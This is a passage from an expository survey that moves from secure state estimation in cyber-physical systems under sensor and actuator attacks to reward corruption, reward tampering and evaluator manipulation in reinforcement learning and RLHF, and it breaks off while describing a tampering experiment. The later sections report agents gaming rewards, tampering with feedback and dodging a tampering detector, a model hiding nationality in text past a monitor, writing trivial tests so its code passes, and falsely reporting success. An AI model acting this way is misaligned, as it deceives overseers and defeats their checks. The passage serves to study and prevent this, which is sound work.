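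A trusted sensor can be useful even if it is imprecise. Suppose a trusted thermometer is accurate to within 2 degrees and reads 20, while three precise but untrusted ones read 20.1, 25 and 25. The true temperature must be between 18 and 22, so the two that read 25 are wrong, even though they form a majority. If both had read 21.5, the trusted thermometer could not have exposed them, but the error would also have done less harm. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) develops this idea for plants whose state changes over time. It combines the set of states that the model predicts with the set that the secure sensors allow, and uses the result to identify which suspicious sensors are under attack.

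Authenticating only some readings, for example with a cryptographic signature, can substitute for authenticating all of them and uses fewer resources. Suppose the water tank gauge in the replay attack example signs every twentieth reading and includes a time stamp so that old readings cannot pass as new. A drain that removes 1 centimetre per step can then lower the tank by at most 20 centimetres before the next signed reading arrives. The gauge's noise has a spread of only 1 centimetre, so a 20-centimetre drop would be obvious. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to refill the tank before each signed reading or steal very little. However, like encryption, a signature does not protect against a counterfeit physical signal at the gauge itself.

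### Attacks on actuators as well as sensors

An operator usually knows which commands the controller sent, and subtracts their effect from the readings. If an attacker changes the commands on their way to the actuators, this subtraction gives the wrong result. Estimating the state then requires a stronger property than observability. A system is *strongly observable* if its readings determine the state even when the commands are unknown.

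In the house with two temperatures, the furnace heats the air, and the walls follow the air slowly. With a thermometer in the air, an unexpected rise could come from warm walls or from extra furnace heat, so an operator who doesn't trust the furnace can't work out the wall temperature. With a thermometer on the walls instead, readings of 12 and then 10.6 determine the air temperature. The walls keep 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 degrees, so the air contributed 1 degree. The air contributes a tenth of its temperature, so it was at 10. The furnace's heat reaches the walls only one step later, so it can't affect this calculation. The next reading gives the next air temperature, so the operator can then work out what the furnace actually did.

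Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) prove the general condition in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*. If an attacker controls at most r actuators and s sensors, an estimator can recover the state, possibly with a delay, if and only if the system is *(2r, 2s)-sparse strongly observable*. This means that the remaining readings still determine the state when any 2s sensors are removed and the commands to any 2r actuators are treated as unknown. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as before, because two competing explanations of the readings can each involve a different set of r attacked actuators and s attacked sensors. With r = 0, the condition reduces to 2s-sparse observability.

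The attacker must still control fewer than half of the sensors, but can control any number of actuators. In the house, the attacker controls the only actuator, the furnace, and an estimator can still determine the state from the wall thermometer. With three wall thermometers, it could do so even if both the furnace and one thermometer were attacked.

### Learning the model from attacked data

An operator who doesn't know how the plant behaves has to learn it from records of past commands and readings. If an attacker has corrupted those records, the operator may learn a model in which the attacker's false readings look normal.

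*Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) solves part of this problem. In its setting, the attacker disturbs the plant rather than the sensors. At each step, an attack occurs with a probability p below one half, and the attacker can then choose almost any disturbance. The operator knows the matrix C, which describes what the sensors measure, but not how the plant evolves or responds to commands.

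Learning is harder when the plant has memory, because each attack also distorts later steps. Without memory, suppose the plant's response is a fixed but unknown multiple of the command, and five experiments, fewer than half of them corrupted, give the multiples 2, 2, 7, 2 and −1. The true multiple must be 2. For plants with memory, Kim and Lavaei's method first fits a model by minimising the sum of unsquared gaps, which limits the influence of large outliers. It then fits the final model using only the steps at which the gap has stayed small for several steps in a row.

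They prove that the result is accurate if p is below both 0.5 and 1 − ρ, where ρ is roughly the fraction of a disturbance that survives from one step to the next. If ρ is 0.3, the method tolerates attacks in almost half of all steps, but if ρ is 0.9, it tolerates them in fewer than one step in ten, because the effects of each attack last so long that few stretches are free of them.

These guarantees also require a "defense filter", which restricts the attacker to certain directions of the state, for instance because the operator has physically secured some components. The guarantees don't cover false sensor readings.

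### Nonlinear plants

A secret probing command cannot expose a well-built attack on a linear plant, but it may expose one on a nonlinear plant, where the response to the probe can depend on the state. For example, suppose a tank has a level gauge, an outlet valve and a flow meter. With the valve open, water flows out at 10 litres a minute when the level is 100 centimetres and at 8 when it is 64. An attacker makes the gauge read 100 when the true level is 64. While the valve is closed, the flow meter reads zero at either level. When the operator opens the valve, the meter reads 8 instead of the expected 10, which exposes the attack.

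*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. The method picks the command that best separates the state estimates obtained from different combinations of sensors. It also continually updates the probability that each sensor is compromised and stops using those that probably are.

*Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (Gootzen and Chong, 2026) extends secure estimation to plants whose equations are linear except for one nonlinear term with a limited slope. The example is a low-voltage power network in which each customer reports a voltage to a monitoring centre at irregular intervals. Gootzen and Chong prove a limit on the estimation error that doesn't depend on the size of the attack, provided that fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted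 and the gaps between readings are short enough. Their simulations gave accurate estimates, but the method requires all customers to report at the same moment, which they concede real customers might not do.

### Banks of estimators

Gootzen and Chong use a *multi-observer*, which finds a trustworthy estimate by checking many estimates against one another. An *observer* is an estimator that updates its estimate with each new reading. If an attacker controls at most q of p sensors, the operator runs one observer for every group of p − q sensors and one for every smaller group of p − 2q. The operator compares each large group's estimate with the estimates of all the small groups inside it, then adopts the estimate of the large group whose largest disagreement with its small groups is smallest.

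Suppose five thermometers read 20.0, 20.1, 19.9, 23 and 23, and at most two are corrupted. The large groups then have three members and the small ones have one. The first three thermometers average 20.0, and each is within 0.1 of that average. The first, fourth and fifth average 22, which is 2 degrees from the first thermometer's reading. The operator therefore adopts 20.0.

The method works because at least one large group is entirely honest, and every large group contains an entirely honest small one. Suppose honest observers are never wrong by more than E. The honest large group then disagrees with its small groups by at most 2E, so the worst disagreement in the winning group is also at most 2E. The winning group contains an honest small group, which is wrong by at most E, so the winning group is wrong by at most 3E, however large the lies are.

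The number of observers grows very quickly. With 20 sensors, including 9 that may be attacked, the operator needs 168,150 observers. *SMT-Based Observer Design for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Chong and colleagues, 2016) replaces the separate observers with a family that shares a single equation for the state, so memory use grows only in proportion to the number of sensors. The method also uses a logical search to avoid comparing all the groups, and it scaled to simulated systems with up to 5,000 sensors.

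### Searching with a satisfiability solver

The logical search uses *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), a technique that pairs a solver for true-or-false puzzles with one for numerical problems. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, introduced it to this field with a program called Imhotep-SMT. They give each sensor a variable bᵢ, which is 1 if the sensor is under attack and 0 if it is not. The program looks for a state and a set of values for the variables that satisfy two requirements:

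- If bᵢ = 0, the readings of sensor i fit the state to within the noise.
- At most q of the variables equal 1.

Suppose five thermometers read 20, 20, 26, 20 and 20, and at most two are under attack. The logic solver first assumes that none are. The numerical solver finds that no temperature fits all five readings, because thermometers 1 and 3 conflict, and returns the rule "1 or 3 is under attack". The logic solver next assumes that only thermometer 1 is under attack, and the numerical solver returns a second rule, "2 or 3 is under attack". Assuming that only thermometer 3 is under attack satisfies both rules, and 20 degrees fits the other four readings.

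Shorter rules make the search faster. There are 1,048,576 ways to label 20 sensors as honest or attacked. A rule stating that at least one of the 20 is under attack eliminates only one labelling, but a rule stating that at least one of two particular sensors is under attack eliminates 262,144. Much of the design effort therefore goes into finding conflicts that involve few sensors. Mishra and colleagues use the same search for noisy systems, with their residual test as the numerical step.

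Imhotep-SMT always finds the right state within the theoretical limit, up to a tolerance for noise, while the ℓ₁ method can give a wrong answer. In simulations, Imhotep-SMT took about a tenth as long as the alternatives. The problem is NP-hard, so some cases will still be slow.

### When the readings fit several states

The 2q theorem rules out a guarantee once half or more of the sensors are under attack, but an estimator may still succeed against a particular attack. Suppose five thermometers read 20, 20, 23, 27 and 31, and the last three are corrupted. The uncorrupted thermometers are in the minority, but they are the only two that agree, so an estimator could identify them by their matching readings. If the three corrupted thermometers all read 27, a majority vote would choose 27 instead. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can recover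 the exact state with more than half of the sensors under attack, under certain conditions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the worst case.

A cautious operator can instead list every state that the readings allow. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, show how long this list can be when an attacker controls up to s of p sensors:

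| Property of the system | States that fit the readings |
|---|---|
| 2s-sparse observable | Only the true state |
| s-sparse observable, but not 2s-sparse | A finite number |
| Not s-sparse observable | Possibly infinitely many |

The finite case follows from counting groups of sensors. At least p − s sensors are uncorrupted, and if the system is s-sparse observable, the measurements from any p − s sensors are consistent with at most one state. The list of possible states therefore has no more entries than there are groups of p − s sensors. This holds even when most sensors are corrupted, as long as the remaining ones can determine the state.

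The operator then looks for an action that is safe for every state on the list. Suppose a medicine store must stay between 15 and 25 degrees and loses 2 degrees an hour without heating. Its three thermometers read 16, 24 and 24, and any two of them may be corrupted. An operator who trusted the majority would leave the heating off, and if the true temperature were 16, the store would fall to 14 within an hour. Heating that adds 2 degrees an hour would hold the store at its current temperature, which is safe whether that is 16 or 24. But if the second and third thermometers read 28 instead, no action would be safe in both cases, because a store at 16 degrees needs heating and one at 28 is already too warm.

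Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving in a plane, with two sensors for each of its two position coordinates and two velocities. An attacker falsified three of the eight sensors. This is fewer than half, but the system is only 1-sparse observable, so an estimator can't be guaranteed to correct even one attack. The readings were consistent with four states, because the position and velocity along one axis could have been both 1 or both 2, and the position along the other axis could have been 1 or 2. A safety filter that allowed for all four states kept the vehicle's positions and velocities within their limits, and changed the planned commands only when necessary.

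In a linear plant, feedback cannot make the possible states converge, because a command has the same effect on each of them. The gap between any two evolves as if there were no controller, and if the plant is unstable, it can grow until no action is safe for both. Tan and colleagues' guarantee for all possible attacks therefore requires that the differences an attacker can hide never affect the safety limits. For the vehicle with one attacked sensor, this holds for limits on velocity but not on position. Each axis has only two sources for position but four for velocity, because its two position sensors can also be used to calculate velocity as the vehicle moves.

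Listing all the possible states is slow when there are many sensors. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) skips the list and directly calculates a cautious limit on which commands are safe. This is much faster but sometimes restricts the controller more than necessary.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to real drones without trusting any sensor in advance. Because measurements are noisy, the filter considers a small region around each possible state and has to find a command that is safe throughout all the regions. The filter worked in simulations and in flight. Its guarantee holds only while such a command exists, which is hard to check beforehand. Against some attacks, no controller can rule out harm. When the filter finds no safe command, the drone is ordered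 to stop and hover, which a fixed-wing aircraft could not do.

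## Reward signals treated as possibly corrupt measurements

A person sets a thermostat's target, so a faulty thermometer gives the controller the wrong temperature but doesn't change the target. In *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train AI systems, the measurement also conveys the goal. A program called the *agent* takes actions that move it from one state to another. In each state it receives a number, the *reward*, and it learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. The usual methods can handle noisy rewards as long as the errors average out. But if the reward in some state is always too high, the agent learns the wrong goal, and a more capable learner only pursues that goal more effectively.

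### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this problem by giving every state s two rewards between 0 and 1. The *true reward* R(s) expresses what the designers want, and the *observed reward* R̂(s) is the number that reaches the agent. A *corruption function* C links them:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)).

Where the channel works, C returns the true reward unchanged. The agent knows its state but not R or C.

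In one example, Amodei and Clark trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20 per cent more than a winning run would have, but lost every race. In the model, the states on this loop have a high observed reward and a true reward of 0. In a hypothetical example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then always shows 1. The model treats a software bug, a deceived supervisor and a hijacked reward channel alike.

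Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, or how much less true reward an agent collects than an optimal agent that knows the true rewards from the start.

### Two worlds with the same observed rewards

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could suffer. They call this a "No Free Lunch" theorem.

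The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. A state with true reward r in the first world has true reward 1 − r in the mirror world, and the mirror world's corruption function undoes this change before applying the original one. The agent therefore observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds.

Suppose the house robot can stay in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or in the kitchen, where it observes 0.2. In the first world, both rewards are true. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen, and the channel turns them into 1 and 0.2.

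| Behaviour over 100 steps | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world | Larger of the two regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the shower | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Always in the kitchen | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Half the time in each | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The two true rewards in each row add up to 100. In general, an agent that collects G over t steps in one world collects t − G in its mirror world. Let M and m be the most and the least that any behaviour could collect in the first world, so the most that any behaviour could collect in the mirror world is t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. The largest regret possible in the first world is M − m, so choosing the first world to make M − m as large as possible proves the theorem.

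As in the proof of the sensor bound, two different situations produce the same readings. But here nothing limits how many readings may be wrong, so the agent cannot rule out any explanation. In the example, a robot that chose its room by coin toss would do as well in the worst case as any other robot.

### Why aiming for the true reward may not help

Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt. They also allow for *safe states*, which the designers know to be uncorrupted, such as the laboratory where they built the agent. The first assumption corresponds to the limit on attacked sensors, and the second to trusted sensors. Limiting the size of the errors would not fit the examples, because the shower's reading is wrong by the maximum possible amount.

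An agent could also treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, and avoid states where it thought a high reward was probably corrupt. This agent can do just as badly as one that maximises the observed reward. Everitt and colleagues prove this even for otherwise easy environments, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common.

Suppose there are six rooms, of which at most two are corrupt.

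| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

An agent that maximises observed reward settles in room 6. An agent that maximises true reward visits every room, then chooses the one it thinks is probably best. If it considers corruption unlikely, it also settles in room 6. If rooms 1 and 6 are the corrupt ones, both agents lose 5/6 at every step, the worst possible result. With n rooms, the loss is 1 − 1/n. A more suspicious agent might prefer room 5, but then its worst case is a world in which rooms 1 and 5 are corrupt. The theorem applies to every agent except those whose initial beliefs never lead them to prefer one room to all the others, and almost no set of beliefs has this property.

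Going back to room 6 does not help, because its reward is wrong in the same way every time. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an adversary corrupts only a portion of the reward samples, so an agent that returns to a state often enough also receives uncorrupted samples from it. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) works out when an attacker who alters the rewards in environments with a linear structure can make a learner adopt behaviour the attacker has chosen. The boat and the shower involve no attacker, and the agent finds the corrupt states itself because they have the highest observed reward.

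### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing". If a household robot receives a corrupt reward in the shower, nothing it observes in the kitchen can show that the reward is wrong.

Other ways of teaching an agent don't have this limitation. The agent might watch a person who knows the true reward, read stories that describe good and bad outcomes, or occasionally receive a careful human evaluation. Everitt and colleagues call these methods *decoupled* reinforcement learning. In their model, an agent in state s receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. The report is blank if s offers no information about s′. A state is corrupt if the reports received there can be false.

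Their example has two states, whose rewards are either 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state.

| Type of feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | State 1 has 0, state 2 has 1 | State 1 has 0, state 2 has 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | State 1 has 0 | State 2 has 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would mean that both states were corrupt, which the assumption excludes. With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could also be (0, 0) if only state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if only state 1 is corrupt, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0).

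The general theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. It can then learn the true reward of every state if, for each state s′, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

A report from a safe state is always right. Among more than 2q reports, at most q are wrong, so the majority is right. The average regret of an agent that maximises true reward then falls to zero over time.

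The two-state example does not meet the second condition, since only two states provide information about each reward and the condition requires more than 2q, which is 2 here. The agent could still learn the rewards because the reports happened to agree. If the reports in state 1 were (0, 1) and those in state 2 were (1, 1), the agent would know that one state was corrupt but not which, just as a car's computer cannot tell which of two disagreeing wheel sensors is wrong.

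Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the second condition only if q is 0, because only one state provides information about each reward. Learning from human evaluations can meet the first condition if the agent receives them in the laboratory, and learning from stories can meet the second because an agent can hear a story almost anywhere. Watching a person is less reliable, because a person's choices mainly reveal the value of states the person can easily reach. Everitt and colleagues construct a two-state case in which only the second state provides evidence about which one the person prefers. The agent misperceives the person's actions there, concludes that the person prefers the second state, and stays in it permanently.

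These conclusions apply to errors that depend on where the agent is. If a supervisor's evaluations were also wrong in the laboratory, the assumption behind the safe state would fail. Everitt and colleagues note that such errors probably need different assumptions.

### Comparison with the sensor theorem

The two conditions match those for an estimator with trusted sensors. The unknown reward function corresponds to the plant's state, and each place where the agent can receive a report corresponds to a sensor.

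The number 2q arises for the same reason. Suppose that exactly 2q states report on s′, none of them safe, and that half report a reward of 0 and half a reward of 1. Either half could be the corrupt one, since each explanation needs only q corrupt states. One more report would break the tie. Everitt and colleagues prove only that their condition is sufficient, and they mention that a slightly weaker one would be enough if the agent first identified corrupt states and ignored them. The tie shows that the condition is also necessary when any rewards, and any false reports from up to q states, are possible. A corrupt state's reports could then be false only about s′, and nothing else would reveal that it is corrupt.

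Voting is easier here than in most plants, because each report about s′ gives its reward directly, not mixed with other unknown quantities.

A plant's controller also gets readings from every sensor at every step, whatever it does, while an agent receives a state's reports only by choosing to go there. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has received every possible report in every state. For ten states, two actions and an average of five steps between the two states furthest apart, the proof's upper limit on the average time this takes is about 20 million steps. The limit is crude, but an agent that stopped exploring early could easily miss the reports that would have corrected it.

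The corruption is also simpler than a sensor attack, because the corruption function never changes and the agent's actions cannot affect it, while an attacker can change the false readings at every step. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can influence the corruption, or if the signal for the agent's state can also be corrupt.

### Choosing at random among good options

When an agent cannot get enough independent reports, it can still limit the damage by not aiming for the very highest reward. In *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, the agent picks at random from all the options above some threshold. In the simplest version, it visits all N states, picks one whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. If high rewards are common, at least (1 − δ)N states qualify. At most q of them are corrupt, so the average true reward per step is at least

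δ · (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². With 1,000 states and one corrupt state, δ is 0.968 and at least 32 states meet the threshold. The regret per step is then at most about 0.06, while an agent that maximised observed reward could have a regret close to 1.

Everitt and colleagues compared a quantilising agent with a standard learning method on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Either one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles had 0.1. The standard method spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. The quantilising agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goal tiles and between 0.05 and 0.38 with one, depending on its threshold. Its results varied widely between runs because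 an unlucky draw leaves it on the corrupt tile.

Quantilisation depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones. The boat race looks favourable, because giving up about 20 per cent of the score would let the agent choose among many winning runs. If tampering gave far more reward than any honest behaviour, the agent would have to give up much more of the score. A version exists for environments where the agent can't stay in one place, but it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

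### Feedback that the agent can physically change

The 2017 model leaves out agents that cause the corruption themselves. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated three-dimensional world where agents can do this. Its motivating example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant could raise its ratings by getting the user hooked on games, since the user's new preferences would be easier to satisfy.

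In REALab, the agent receives feedback as the distance between two blocks. If the base block is at position 0 and the feedback is 3, the simulator puts the other block at position 3. If the agent then pushes the base block back to −50, it reads 53. The simulator keeps placing the second block relative to the base block's original position, so every later reading is also 50 too high.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this world to test a remedy. A supervisor scores possible actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval now and has no reason to set up future rewards. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

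Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor scores 1, or move the block, which the supervisor scores 0 but which adds 10 to the next reading. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it gets a reading of 1 for working and 10 for moving the block, so it learns to move the block. Suppose instead that it asks about an action drawn separately from the one it takes, and that it moves the block in half of all steps. Its average reading is 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about moving the block. The average is 1 higher for working, which is the true difference.

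The proof makes this general. After asking about action k, the agent changes its policy in proportion to (d + c)∇log π(k), where d is the supervisor's true score, c is the error added by tampering, and ∇log π(k) is the change that makes k more likely. Because c depends only on the action taken, and the agent drew k independently, the error's average contribution is

E[c] · E[∇log π(k)] = 0.

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely. This argument assumes that tampering shifts the answers to all questions by the same amount, but it doesn't require a safe state or an honest majority.

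Uesato and colleagues tested several agents on an apple-collecting task. Small apples were worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10, and collecting it ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
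| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards that the agent could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows show results for policy gradients, the learning method in the proof. With Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval, even without decoupling. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they happened to pass them. Decoupling removed most of this tampering. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separately trained agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and often escaped detection.

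These results are good evidence about the incentive, but they come from only two training runs per method, and the approval was very accurate. It came from a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody had carried out, which may be harder than judging their results.

The assumption about equal shifts is also strong. If moving the block added 10 only to answers about moving the block, the agent in the example would see 5 for that action and 1 for working. Moving the block would score higher than working whenever the agent did it in more than a tenth of steps. Uesato and colleagues concede that many real settings, and REALab itself, break the assumption. They suspect that the method still works if such actions are rare enough at each step, as it did in their experiments, but they have not proved it.

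### Approval that does not depend on outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the same line of work for language models. Its agent also maximises only the immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this estimate on what happens afterwards, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that would raise its reward at a later step.

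In one test, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, and its code passed them but did badly on better tests. In another, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its rewritten text, and a monitor did not notice. MONA prevented both behaviors, and it also prevented an agent in a grid world from blocking a camera to score twice.

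Farquhar and colleagues then made approval depend on outcomes by running a frozen copy of the model to the end of the task and using its result as the approval. In the loan test, the agent soon learned to convey the nationality to the frozen copy, and the decisions depended on nationality again. Keeping approval independent of an action's consequences therefore seems to matter as much as making the agent short-sighted. However, this independence also means that an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise as good. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as flattering the overseer.

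### Objectives that give no reason to tamper

Another approach keeps ordinary rewards but changes what the agent maximises. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if rewiring the reward yields more than any genuine reward, an agent that maximises its total reward will rewire it whenever it can. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to stop a sufficiently capable agent, so they look for objectives under which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

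The main example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent would make the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect them all.

In *current reward function optimisation*, the agent judges future states by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing from having a more generous function later. An agent that foresees how a new function would change its own later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its function would never change neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, so it receives the correction in passing and collects diamonds as intended. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues recommend the second kind if letting users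 correct the function matters more than protecting it from accidents. Their argument requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, which is not the case if, for example, other people cooperate with the agent because of the function it has.

Alternatively, the agent can treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed true reward that it cannot change. It then has a reason to visit the user and none to falsify what it learns. But the agent never observes the true reward, so the designers must supply a model of how the corrections relate to it. If the model is wrong, the agent may ignore genuine corrections or believe false ones. The agent may also value information so much that it interrogates the user by force. In a third version, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy.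 This requires no such model, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

None of these designs stops an agent from falsifying the inputs to its reward function. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its satellite receiver so that it appears to have reached its destination. The remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. A car that knows its receiver is wrong doesn't believe it has arrived, so it gets no reward. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations contain enough information to reveal the truth. If a false signal fit everything else the car had observed, the car's belief would be wrong too.

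*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), an earlier analysis of agents that judge the future by their current goals, raises the more basic objection that protection against self-modification is "of little consolation" if the original goal is bad.

### A practical test of judging by current goals

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) implemented the idea in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When a reward differs clearly from what the agent predicted, their method simulates two short periods of further training, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of reward and keeps the experience only if the policy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

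In one task, the agent should push a box upwards, but a tile at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5. Training on the bonus would produce a policy that moves the box down. That policy scores lower under the current estimate, so the program discards the experience. If collecting the bonus does not interfere with moving the box up, the program keeps the experience. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

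The guarantee holds if the current estimate of any policy's return is never wrong by more than ε. The errors can then bring the two scores closer together by at most 2ε, so the program rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. But the true reward is in doubt, so the estimate has to be accurate from the start. Opryshko and colleagues therefore first trained the agent on data without any reward hacking. In the box task, the method did no better than ordinary training without this stage, while 300 steps of it were enough in every run. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward estimate after this stage worked as well as the full method.

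In a tomato-watering task, a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when the program scored policies with a model that tracked the real tomatoes, which amounts to having a trusted sensor. The method would not have helped with the boat race, because a policy of circling scores well if the initial estimate already assigns value to the targets in the lagoon.

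## Human evaluators whose judgments the trained system can influence

The agents in REALab corrupted their feedback by pushing a block. Developers of large language models rely mostly on people's judgments, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and a judgment can go wrong in more ways than a block's position can. The model in training supplies the answers that people compare, and it may also do part of its work out of their sight, change what they believe or want, or tire them out.

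### A loop with a person as the sensor

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps, which developers usually repeat:

1. The model produces answers, and people, called *evaluators*, judge them.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a second program that learns to predict these judgments.
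3. A training algorithm adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point.

In control engineering terms, the language model is the plant, the evaluator is the sensor and the training algorithm is the controller. The reward model is an estimator that stands in for the sensor between readings. The true quality of the answers is the state, which nobody observes directly.

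Evaluators often say only which of two answers they prefer. The reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, and developers fit it as if evaluators chose the first answer with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance. The scores are fitted to evaluators' choices, so an answer they choose 73 per cent of the time gets a score 1 higher than its rival's. Evaluators' random mistakes mostly average out over many comparisons, as sensor noise does. But a comparison records only which answer evaluators chose, not why they chose it.

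A house furnace can raise the thermometer's reading only by producing heat, but a language model can raise its ratings by giving better answers or by doing anything else that evaluators happen to reward.

Training on human approval can teach an assistant to mislead its evaluators even if it has no intent to deceive them. Suppose an assistant admits 90 per cent of its failures at a task and wrongly reports success in the other 10 per cent. Users who can't check the result approve 20 per cent of the admissions and 80 per cent of the false reports. The developer then retrains the assistant to imitate the approved answers, in the proportions in which users approved them. False reports make up 31 per cent of its answers about failed tasks after one round, 64 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three.

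*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has *intent* if it does something like reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. A system can have the incentive and never act on it, for example because training was too short for it to learn the behaviour. If it can hardly influence anyone, it probably has no such incentive.

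### Supplying the answers that people compare

Evaluators can compare only the answers the model produces. If all its good answers share some unrelated feature, the comparisons can't show whether people prefer those answers for their quality or for the feature. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested how far RLHF spreads the feature in this case.

To create a model with this problem on purpose, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to answer prompts containing the phrase "can you" in one of two ways, each about half of the time. One kind of answer was accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the question. The other never mentioned AI but was useless and told the user to do something harmful. They then put this model through ordinary RLHF. It answered 5,120 prompts four times each, and GPT-4.1, standing in for a human evaluator, ranked the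 answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model learned from pairs made up of the best and worst answers to each prompt.

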